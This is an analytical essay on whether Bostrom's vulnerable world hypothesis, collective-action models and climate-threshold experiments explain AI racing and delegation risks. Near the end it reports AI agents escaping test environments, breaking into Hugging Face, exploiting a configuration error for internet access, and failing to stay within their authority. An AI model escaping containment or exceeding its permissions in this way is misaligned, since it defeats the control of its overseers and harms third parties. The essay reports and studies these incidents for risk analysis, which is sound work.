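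The comparison with storms fails when one tries to apply the Type-2b category. Forecasters can measure the wind before a storm arrives, but nobody can measure in advance how much damage delegation to AI will do. One has to decide whether delegation would be devastating before using the label, so the label can't help with that decision.

The threshold is also a choice. *Against racing to AGI* counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. A danger that would kill 500 million people meets that standard but falls short of the 15 per cent of humanity in Bostrom's definition.

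The members of a useful category should also have something in common besides their size. People who prepare for one hurricane are largely prepared for the next, but the Type-2b cases are less alike. Bostrom points out that in "worse global warming" dangerous emissions take time to build up, so states could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. A runaway mob might spread too fast for that, and he thinks stopping it could require unprecedented surveillance powers. Someone who knew only that delegation was a Type-2b vulnerability would not know which of these cases it resembled.

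### Comparing different technologies

A better defence of the label "Type-2b" is that it belongs to a typology. Bostrom groups the small harms of many people with easy mass destruction and incentives for a first strike, so that a government can ask the same questions about an office program, a virus and a missile. The economics of collective action can't replace the whole typology, because a Type-1 vulnerability is not a collective action problem. Someone who wants to destroy a city would not be better off if everyone with the same aim agreed not to act on it.

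One such question is how many people a government would have to stop. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would still succeed, and if the weapon were a sufficiently deadly virus, one would be enough to devastate civilization. With a Type-2b vulnerability, a government could prevent devastation without stopping nearly everyone. Suppose devastation follows if half of humanity does something, and 60 per cent would like to do it. Stopping a fifth of those people would reduce the share to 48 per cent, which would prevent the devastation even if almost four billion people went on doing it.

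Bostrom also argues that better motives could help more against some vulnerabilities than others. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the danger from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each power of ten in between as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if the weapon's power fell within a narrow band, which on these assumptions happens about 8 per cent of the time. But in a Type-2a case, a change of attitude in two governments could remove most of the danger.

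These comparisons are useful, and nobody would think to make them from a payoff table for one technology. But much of the typology has a counterpart in writing on structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structure correspond roughly to Type-1, Type-0 and the two varieties of Type-2. They published their article in the same year as Bostrom's paper, and Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments.

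Bostrom differs most clearly in dividing structural cases by whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones do the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss nuclear stability, which depends on a few governments, alongside the loss of privacy, which countless companies and customers contribute to. Bostrom's division separates a race to launch superintelligence from everyday delegation. Olson's contrast between small and large groups could produce a similar division, but it is based on how easily groups organize, while Bostrom's is based on how much harm one member can do.

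A name can also affect behaviour without adding any information. *Theory roulette* warns that treating climate change as a hard coordination problem may make people behave as the model predicts. The same could happen in AI development if developers were playing a coordination game, because a company that expected its rivals to race would have more reason to race itself. The warning applies equally to "tragedy of the commons" and "Type-2b", so it is a reason to use both terms carefully but doesn't favour either.

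### An earlier vocabulary of vulnerability

The semi-anarchic default condition draws attention to society's weak defences as well as to dangerous inventions. That emphasis predates 2019. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) criticized research on human extinction for concentrating on spectacular events, such as asteroid impacts and pandemics. They thought slower processes and ordinary institutional failures could be just as deadly, and had presented these ideas at a conference in 2016.

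Their vocabulary comes from disaster studies. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a disaster only if buildings or institutions can fail in an earthquake (vulnerability) and stand where one occurs (exposure). Liu and colleagues write this as a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Taken literally, the formula implies that halving a society's vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. If a crop disease threatened the world's food, scientists could try to prevent it, but farmers could also plant more varieties so that the disease destroyed less of the harvest. Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so extreme that no preparation would help, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable.

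One typology sorts vulnerabilities by how people bring them about. Some come from omission, such as the lack of a system for deflecting asteroids or of effective global institutions. Others come from negligence, as when much of the world relies on computer chips with the same security flaw. The vulnerabilities include "perverse incentives" that block coordination and "Moloch" traps, in which competition pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. These cover much of what Bostrom means by limited global governance and much of what an economist means by a collective action problem.

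They also applied the idea to AI without assuming superintelligence. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might not be catastrophic in themselves but could damage trust and international cooperation so badly that people fail to deal with other dangers. This anticipates part of the later worry that delegation weakens the institutions that would have to respond to it.

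Concern about weak institutions is older still. *Endgame Philosophy* discusses Bostrom alongside the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975 and thought durable public institutions were essential because people are inevitably a danger to one another. The vocabulary of disaster studies is also still in use. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction on hazards that could lead to global catastrophe when combined with vulnerabilities and exposures.

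Type-2b is nevertheless more precise than Liu and colleagues' scheme in some respects. They list the failure to coordinate on climate change as a vulnerability and extreme climate change itself as an exposure, so one problem appears under two headings. They also hold that a vulnerable society collapses only after some outside shock, however small. Delegation to AI might need no such shock, because the many small harms could add up to the catastrophe. Bostrom's definition allows for this and specifies that the people responsible are numerous and have ordinary motives.

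The older vocabulary is better suited to dangers that cause harm indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) builds on Liu and colleagues and on Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. An AI arms race could do this by raising the chance of nuclear war, or by diverting money and attention from preparing for pandemics. Such a race would deserve attention even if the AI systems it produced never devastated anything, but it would be a Type-2b vulnerability only if many small contributions to it eventually led to devastation.

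## Whether the size of the possible loss changes the incentives

A Type-2b vulnerability differs from an overfished bay chiefly in how much people stand to lose. If the size of the possible loss changes how people behave, what economists know about ordinary commons could be a poor guide to cases where the loss would be devastating. Predictions based on ordinary commons could even be too pessimistic, because people who saw that they were about to ruin themselves would have a strong reason to stop.

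### How large the loss has to be

In the ten-developer example, skipping a safety step earned a developer 3 and added one percentage point to the risk of a disaster in which it would lose 100. If each developer would lose 400 instead, the expected loss from skipping rises from 1 to 4, which is more than the 3 it earns. No developer then skips the step, even without a treaty or regulator.

Developers stop skipping steps when the loss passes 300. If the loss is below 30, skipping also suits them as a group, because each skipped step loses the group less than the 3 it gains. They have a collective action problem only when the loss is between 30 and 300.

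Suppose instead that there are 1,000 developers. Each still gains 3 by skipping but adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk, so if they all skip, the total added risk is still ten points. Skipping raises a developer's own expected loss by a ten-thousandth of what it would lose in the disaster, so it would hold back only if that loss were more than 30,000.

| Loss to each developer | Ten developers | 1,000 developers |
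|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | All skip, which suits the group | All skip, which suits the group |
| 30 to 300 | All skip, to the group's cost | All skip, to the group's cost |
| 300 to 30,000 | Nobody skips | All skip, to the group's cost |
| Above 30,000 | Nobody skips | Nobody skips |

Adding more developers doesn't have this effect by itself. If the 1,000 had to share the same total gain as the ten, each would earn 0.03 by skipping, and a loss of 300 would again deter them. The incentive depends on how much an actor gains for each bit of risk it adds. Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, so extra developers would probably mean smaller gains for each. Delegation is different because an office worker who saves an hour by using AI doesn't reduce the hours others can save.

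### Why ruin may not deter people

Each person can lose only so much. Suppose four billion people delegate so much to AI that everyone eventually dies, and each contributes equally. For someone who values their own life at £10 million, the cost to themselves of their own contribution is a quarter of a penny. A selfish person would accept that to save £1. A worse disaster would not change the calculation, because nobody has more than one life to lose. Similarly, a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. For the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it makes no difference whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a billion.

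The limit disappears if people treat ruin as infinitely bad. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses a theorem by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which larger and larger catastrophes remain likely enough that the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that each country would then want to cut emissions as fast as it could, whatever the others did, so nobody would need a treaty. But people do not behave as if their losses were unlimited. As the economist Kenneth Arrow objected, such preferences imply that people would accept any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk of death, yet they cross busy roads to save a few minutes.

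If the possible loss is large compared with the gain, self-interest leads to devastation only when actors each have little effect on the outcome, doubt the danger, would escape the harm, or expect rivals to cause it anyway.

Frontier developers are large enough to affect the chance of catastrophe individually. In Gan's model, one lab out of three could substantially reduce that chance by slowing down. If developers are racing towards a disaster, the reason must be something other than each being too small to make a difference.

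Developers may doubt the danger. Suppose a developer facing a loss of 400 thinks that skipping a step adds half a percentage point to the risk, when it really adds one. It puts its expected loss at 2 instead of 4, so it skips the step. If ten developers make separate estimates, the most optimistic may skip even if the other nine judge the risk correctly. Developers do take the danger seriously in general. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. But a developer can agree with that statement and still think its own next model is safe enough.

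Developers may also escape much of the harm if a disaster mainly affects the public. Bostrom's "safe first strike" likewise depends on the attacker expecting to suffer little damage.

When players fear their rivals, a larger possible loss can fail to deter them or even make the outcome worse. In Tan's model, where each player expects to suffer the ruin whether or not it deploys, a larger loss only widens the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. If each player's loss from ruin were 2,000 instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example, the top of that region would rise from 262.5 to 512.5. Tan also expects that a smaller, earlier disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the winner would still take the prize. That seems too confident, because such a disaster could lead governments to intervene or persuade each player that the other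 would now hold back.

Developers' public statements fit this fear of rivals fairly well. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies, soon supported Amodei's call to pace the frontier. People who dismissed the danger would have little reason to want everyone to slow down, though they might have another motive. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

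A person could be certain that delegation will ruin the world within their lifetime and still gain by delegating, because their own contribution is too small for their restraint to prevent the ruin. People are even less likely to hold back if they doubt the harm will happen or expect it to fall on a later generation. Bostrom's Type-2b definition requires a great many actors who each do slight damage, which is enough to stop a severe loss from deterring them. His Type-2a definition has no such condition, so his examples of that type need another reason why a severe loss doesn't deter actors, such as fear of a rival.

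### Thresholds that everyone can see

Every skipped step in the ten-developer example adds the same amount of risk. Some dangers instead depend on a threshold, as when an ice sheet stays intact up to a certain amount of warming and then collapses. Barrett shows that a known threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if the loss beyond it is large enough.

In one of his examples, 20 countries decide how far to cut their emissions. A country that cuts *q* units pays *q*²/2. Each unit that anyone cuts slows gradual climate change, which is worth 1 to every country. If total cuts, *Q*, fall short of 600, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, *L*. One country's payoff is therefore:

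*Q* − *q*²/2 if *Q* is at least 600

*Q* − *q*²/2 − *L* if *Q* is less than 600

An equal share is 30 units, which costs a country 450 and leaves it with 600 − 450 = 150. A country that cut only 1 unit while the others did their share would get 571 − 0.5 = 570.5, but the total would miss the threshold and the country would lose *L*. Cutting its full share is therefore better for the country if *L* is more than 420.5. The 20 countries are then playing a coordination game, and a treaty can succeed just by assigning each country its share. If *L* is between 50 and 420.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If *L* is below 50, preventing the catastrophe costs more than it is worth.

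The threshold has this effect because, if the other countries do exactly their share, a small shortfall by any one country causes the whole catastrophe.

An unknown threshold removes much of that effect. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 500 to 700, so that safety is guaranteed only if each country cuts 35 units. The 35th unit would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 200 and cost the country 34 more than it gained from slower warming. A country would cut that unit only if *L* were at least 6,800, although the group would benefit from guaranteeing safety once *L* reached 150. With *L* at 1,000, self-interested countries would cut 1 unit each, just as if there were no threshold. Barrett's table gives 11,560 and 113 instead of 6,800 and 150. His figures do not follow from the payoffs he states, but the gap between the country's interest and the group's is very large on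 either calculation.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does much less damage, because countries can plan for the average loss. Barrett compares this to the Millennium Bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. Everyone knew the date, but nobody knew how bad the failures would be. He also suggests, "with tongue in cheek", a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a chosen level, so that countries would know exactly where the threshold was.

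### Experiments with catastrophic thresholds

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without communicating with each other. If the group had paid in at least €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. If everyone paid €2 a round, each player would be sure of keeping €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid anything.

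When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, half of the ten groups reached the target. At 50 or 10 per cent, groups generally failed, so a larger expected loss made people more willing to contribute. Failing was sensible at 10 per cent, since a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36. Barrett thinks the other groups at 90 per cent failed mainly because the players could not communicate.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), players cooperated even when they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for triggering it.

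In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how much the players knew about the threshold. Each member of a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, each member lost €15. The players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding. Ten groups played under each version of the threshold, with these results.

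| Number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | 0% |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | 0% |

Cooperation vanished where it did because an extra chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost. Each €1 chip returned €0.05 to the buyer, so its net cost was €0.95. If the threshold lay between 145 and 155, one more chip cut the chance of losing €15 by about ten percentage points, which was worth roughly €1.50. With a range of 140 to 160, a chip was worth only about €0.75, so a selfish player would not buy it. Even with the narrower range, only four groups in ten succeeded.

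In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a late warning could still help a group reach its target. They had 240 people play a game like Milinski's, with $40 each and time for proposals and pledges. Some groups knew they needed $120. Others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning after five rounds that narrowed the range. Measured against a target of $120, 90 per cent of the fully informed groups succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. The success rate was 40 per cent for groups whose warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and 70 per cent for those whose warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

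With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning paid the $132 that guaranteed safety, although that was just $22 per player. But groups that stayed uncertain paid in about $101 on average, while Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that purely selfish players would have paid about $11. People respond to uncertainty in the direction Barrett's theory predicts, but they are much less selfish than it assumes.

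### No agreed threshold for AI

The players in these experiments always knew that a threshold existed and at least the range it lay in. Researchers don't agree on how capable an AI system would have to be before nobody could control it, or on how many decisions people could hand over to AI before their institutions were unable to recover. The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would show how far delegation had gone but not how far it could safely go. The players also won no prize for coming first, so the games resemble treaty negotiations more than a race.

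The experiments are somewhat more relevant to racing than to delegation, because they involved small groups. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters such as China and the United States. If a climate threshold can't be avoided unless they cut emissions, each has a reason to do so once it is confident that enough others will act. A leading AI developer could be in the same position.

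Developers might also restrain themselves without the threat of a sudden catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves even if the risk rises gradually, because each knows how far safety research has advanced and can see the other speed up. Real companies would still have to agree on how far safety research had advanced, and they might dispute this if the answer required one of them to stop.

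Even a known threshold would do little to restrain delegation. Suppose everyone knows that disaster follows if more than half of four billion users delegate too much, but the share who will do so could be anything from 45 to 55 per cent. That range covers 400 million people, so the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome is about one in 400 million. Someone who valued their life at £10 million would pay only 2.5p to remove that risk. In a large group, uncertainty about what other people will do has much the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold. The same is true in Bostrom's thought experiment about a profitable action that devastates civilization if half the world takes it.

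### Whether AI differs from climate change

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an online essay, argues that climate change gets easier to solve with time, whereas the race to AGI does not. As the climate deteriorates, everyone can see the damage, and a country gains less by continuing to pollute. Countries also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish those that cheat. The essay therefore expects a prisoner's dilemma to become a coordination game. The race to AGI might be decided in a single round, with the first company to build it gaining a growing lead after making progress that its rivals could not see. A company could then do best by racing even if everyone else cooperated.

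In every prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by defecting while others cooperate. A country that burns cheap coal while others cut their emissions gains this way, as does a lone AI racer. But the country mostly saves money, whereas the AI racer might acquire lasting power over everyone else, so it would take a larger loss to deter it. The essay is also too hopeful about climate change, since Barrett's results suggest that even a frightening threat may not produce cooperation if nobody knows where the threshold is.

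The essay gives the strongest objection to its own argument, which is that a developer racing alone may lose control of what it builds. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 50 to each of two developers, and that a developer racing alone gains 100 if its system is safe and loses 400 if it is not. It expects to do better by racing than by restraint if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. If the loss were 900, that threshold would fall to 5 per cent. A larger possible loss does discourage racing, but a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent races in both cases. Evidence that powerful systems fail in ways their makers did not intend could therefore do more to slow that developer than a more frightening account of the consequences.

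Nuclear weapons also offered an advantage to whoever struck first, and the superpowers still avoided a nuclear war. The essay attributes this partly to the threat of retaliation, and argues that a country that lost the race to superintelligence could not retaliate in a comparable way. It also says AI development is harder to verify than nuclear testing, which can shake the ground and leave traces in the air. But a country that was falling behind might have another way to deter its rival. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. For the threat to work, each side would have to detect the other's progress before it was too late to act.

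## Whether catastrophe is the default outcome

Collective-action models of an AI race take the risk of disaster as an input, so they don't show that disaster is likely. Neither does the concept of structural risk, which covers car crashes as well as world wars. The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world adopts policing or global governance that Bostrom calls "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented". If the hypothesis holds for AI, it adds to the other two accounts the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

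### The argument in three premises

Bostrom's paper does not work through the prediction for AI, but someone who wanted to apply it could argue as follows:

1. AI will reach a level at which racing or delegation could devastate civilization.
2. Developers and users will still have strong incentives to race or delegate at that level.
3. Existing institutions and voluntary restraint will not be enough to stop them.

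The conclusion would be that devastation is extremely likely unless governance becomes much stronger. This is hard to establish because it depends on all three premises. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three only a 73 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of all three, she would need to be more than 98 per cent sure of each.

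The argument also moves from "could" in its first premise to "extremely likely" in its conclusion, a step that is justified only if the risks are very large or repeated.

The hypothesis predicts devastation only while the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, so even a sound argument for it would not show that devastation is almost certain overall. Suppose devastation is 95 per cent likely in that condition and 5 per cent likely outside it, and the world has a 60 per cent chance of leaving it in time. The overall chance of devastation is then 41 per cent. Someone can also fear AI a great deal without accepting the default claim. Even the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in Gan's model of a race is lower than "almost certainly", the phrase Bostrom uses when he first explains the hypothesis.

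### How dangerous AI could become

AI systems have begun to cause damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. These are signs of growing capability and weak control, but the harm so far is tiny compared with Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths.

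In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about how much harm 24 AI risks might cause. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

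One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which developers or states become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about 7 per cent with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger.

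A catastrophe in this survey could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while Bostrom's threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They add that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. But one of those tournaments published its results in 2023, long before the systems that broke into Hugging Face existed.

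None of these figures is close to "extremely likely", but they only cover the period to 2030, and the hypothesis sets no time limit. The estimated effect of pragmatic measures is a bigger problem for Bostrom, because if ordinary efforts would cut the danger from racing by more than half, extraordinary governance may not be necessary. This evidence is only suggestive, since each expert had to imagine what the measures would be, and a measure that prevents a million deaths might not prevent a billion.

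The survey covers delegation under "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes handing key decisions to AI systems. This was not among the five most severe risks, although experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may make it easier to imagine a security disaster than a gradual social change, so the survey could understate the danger of delegation.

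Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue, without relying on Bostrom's urn, that delegating work to AI makes society vulnerable by default. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more critical work, with wider permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that a malfunction could put them beyond human control. In their view, solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat for ever.

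How convincing this is depends on whether the risk falls over time. If the state of vulnerability brought a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year, the total chance would reach 50 per cent after about 69 years and keep rising. If people learned from malfunctions and halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and many of the events they consider would do great but containable damage. They also exclude gradual human disempowerment from their analysis, so they offer little support for the view that millions of harmless-looking decisions to delegate would end in devastation.

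### Whether the incentives will last

In theory, AI companies could slow down at any time. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. More capable systems could intensify competition and the pursuit of profit, since they would be worth more to whoever had them.

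A company can even cite safety as a reason to stay near the front. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its responsible practices to attract staff and customers. TheZvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to pursue this strategy, and that its racing gives rivals more reason to hurry. The essay adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

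But incentives can change as the danger becomes clearer, because frontier developers are few enough for a large expected loss to deter them. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public this year while it continues its safety work, though such a delay can have several reasons.

Neither racing nor delegation comfortably satisfies both premises. The first premise is more plausible for racing, because it is easier to see how one uncontrollable system could cause devastation than how many small transfers of work could. But the racers' self-interest might prevent that catastrophe. The second premise is more plausible for delegation, because each person has too little effect on the outcome for even a well-supported warning to deter them.

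### Whether institutions can keep up

Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei first called on the industry to pace itself, the United States had no new law to enforce this. Eleven weeks is too short a time to judge a legislature. Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after chemists first warned about the ozone layer.

The ozone treaty is the best example of a world without strong global governance solving a problem that could have become very serious, and Bostrom concedes the case in a note. Countries have since stopped nearly all production of the gases it covers. The semi-anarchic default condition lacks a *reliable* way to solve global problems, so one success doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it does show that limited governance is sometimes enough.

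However, the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few chemical companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from phasing out the gases even if no other country did, because it would prevent so many cases of skin cancer. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join. Racing to build AI also involves few producers, but frontier AI has no harmless substitute, and governments think their security depends on it. Delegation to AI involves many actors, so governments would have a small group to regulate only if they targeted the companies that supply the AI.

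Speed is another difference. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. A response as slow as the ozone treaty would take more than three times that long. Governments can act faster in an emergency, but they would need to recognize it in time.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case than ozone, because they involve states' vital security interests. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties. This record is some evidence that rivalry need not end in disaster, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that companies can copy and sell, because the scarcity of plutonium explains much of the nuclear record.

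The economist Robin Hanson, responding on his blog to an early version of Bostrom's paper, thought that people who look for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for its unnoticed costs. For example, a single global authority could make a mistake everywhere at once, whereas separate countries can learn from one another's failures. On Bostrom's broad definition of technology, a new way of governing could itself be a black ball.

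This weakens the suggestion that leaving the default condition would make the world safe, but it doesn't show that the world is safe now. Hanson's doubt is therefore mainly about how to respond to a vulnerability, and it doesn't refute the prediction itself.

### A friendly world

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite to Bostrom's view and calls it the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now.

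The two hypotheses are not exact opposites. If the most dangerous technology possible had a 40 per cent chance of ending civilization, the world would still be friendly by Nielsen's definition. If some technology were nearly certain to kill a quarter of humanity but spare the rest, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and could still be friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen regards his wording as provisional and expects a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns these intermediate positions, where catastrophe is a serious risk but far from certain.

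For most of his life, Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world. He thought societies should pursue science vigorously and restrict only plainly harmful uses, such as leaded petrol. The long record of beneficial inventions seems to support this view, but he now doubts how much it proves, because a civilization can be in danger for reasons it doesn't yet understand. For example, William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

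Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark, one experiment could set the whole landscape alight. They could not have judged this danger from thousands of years without a fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example shows that such a trap is possible, but it is no evidence that people on Earth are in one.

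Nielsen doubts that anyone can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual sense. People will never explore all possible technologies, and if someone did invent a cheap way to destroy the world, that wouldn't show disaster had been nearly inevitable. The danger of an invention also depends on what else exists. Fire threatens a city much less if the city has fire engines and flame-resistant buildings. He thinks people therefore fall back on intuitions from their own training, and that a physicist, who has studied chain reactions, will find hidden dangers more plausible than an economist will.

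For Nielsen, whether the world is friendly or vulnerable is a crux in debates about catastrophic risk. He uses Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to ask how dangerous technology could become. To explain why people would build superintelligence despite the danger, he draws on economics and calls safety a collective action problem.

### An invention that people can already study

Bostrom's urn is persuasive partly because nobody can see the next ball, but people can already examine AI. They can test models, read the records of what agents did, and count the companies competing to build it. Once they have this evidence, the claim that the urn contains a black ball somewhere may add nothing to their assessment of AI, just as someone who has identified a mushroom's species learns nothing more about it from the fact that some mushrooms are poisonous. The urn could still contain a deadly virus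 even if AI proved safe, and nobody would need the urn to explain a disaster that AI caused.

This objection works well for current systems but is weaker for later ones, which nobody can test yet and which might behave differently. In a memo quoted by Ya Libnan, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Still, evidence about how control weakens as models improve would be more useful than a general claim about inventions.

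Nielsen's notes suggest a better reason to keep the general hypothesis in mind. He expects superintelligence to discover and create phenomena with rules that nobody yet suspects. Even if advanced AI is not itself a black ball, it could therefore discover other dangerous technologies much faster than people do.

A small example came in November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The White House later repeated its assessment that such discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

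Suppose one major discovery in a thousand is a black ball. A civilization that makes 100 major discoveries in a decade has about a 10 per cent chance of drawing at least one black ball, whereas one that uses AI to make 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The slower civilization might draw the same ball eventually, but it would have longer to prepare. AI would also speed up defences, such as vaccines and better encryption, so the net effect depends on which discoveries come first.

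A study of present models could therefore miss one way Bostrom's hypothesis is relevant to AI progress. But the danger would often be a weapon that a few people could use, which is a Type-1 vulnerability. A faster race would bring such a weapon closer, but a firm's delegation of its purchasing to AI would have little to do with it. Nielsen's point gives no reason to think that delegation itself leads to devastation.

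### What AI companies did in 2026

The third premise, that institutions and voluntary restraint will not be enough, is the easiest of the three to compare with recent events. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Several pauses followed anyway. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after blocking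 internet access and having teams of AI agents look for other ways out. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model to research more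 capable successors during the model's first 14 days.

Not everyone slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, if Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is right.

| Account | What someone who held it would expect | What fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Restraint eventually falls short | Nothing yet, because the hypothesis sets no date |
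| Structural risk | When one company slows down, others take its place | Companies under similar pressure behaved differently |
| Collective action, as a prisoner's dilemma | A company pauses only when pausing serves its own interests | Anthropic's November delay, if it was costly |
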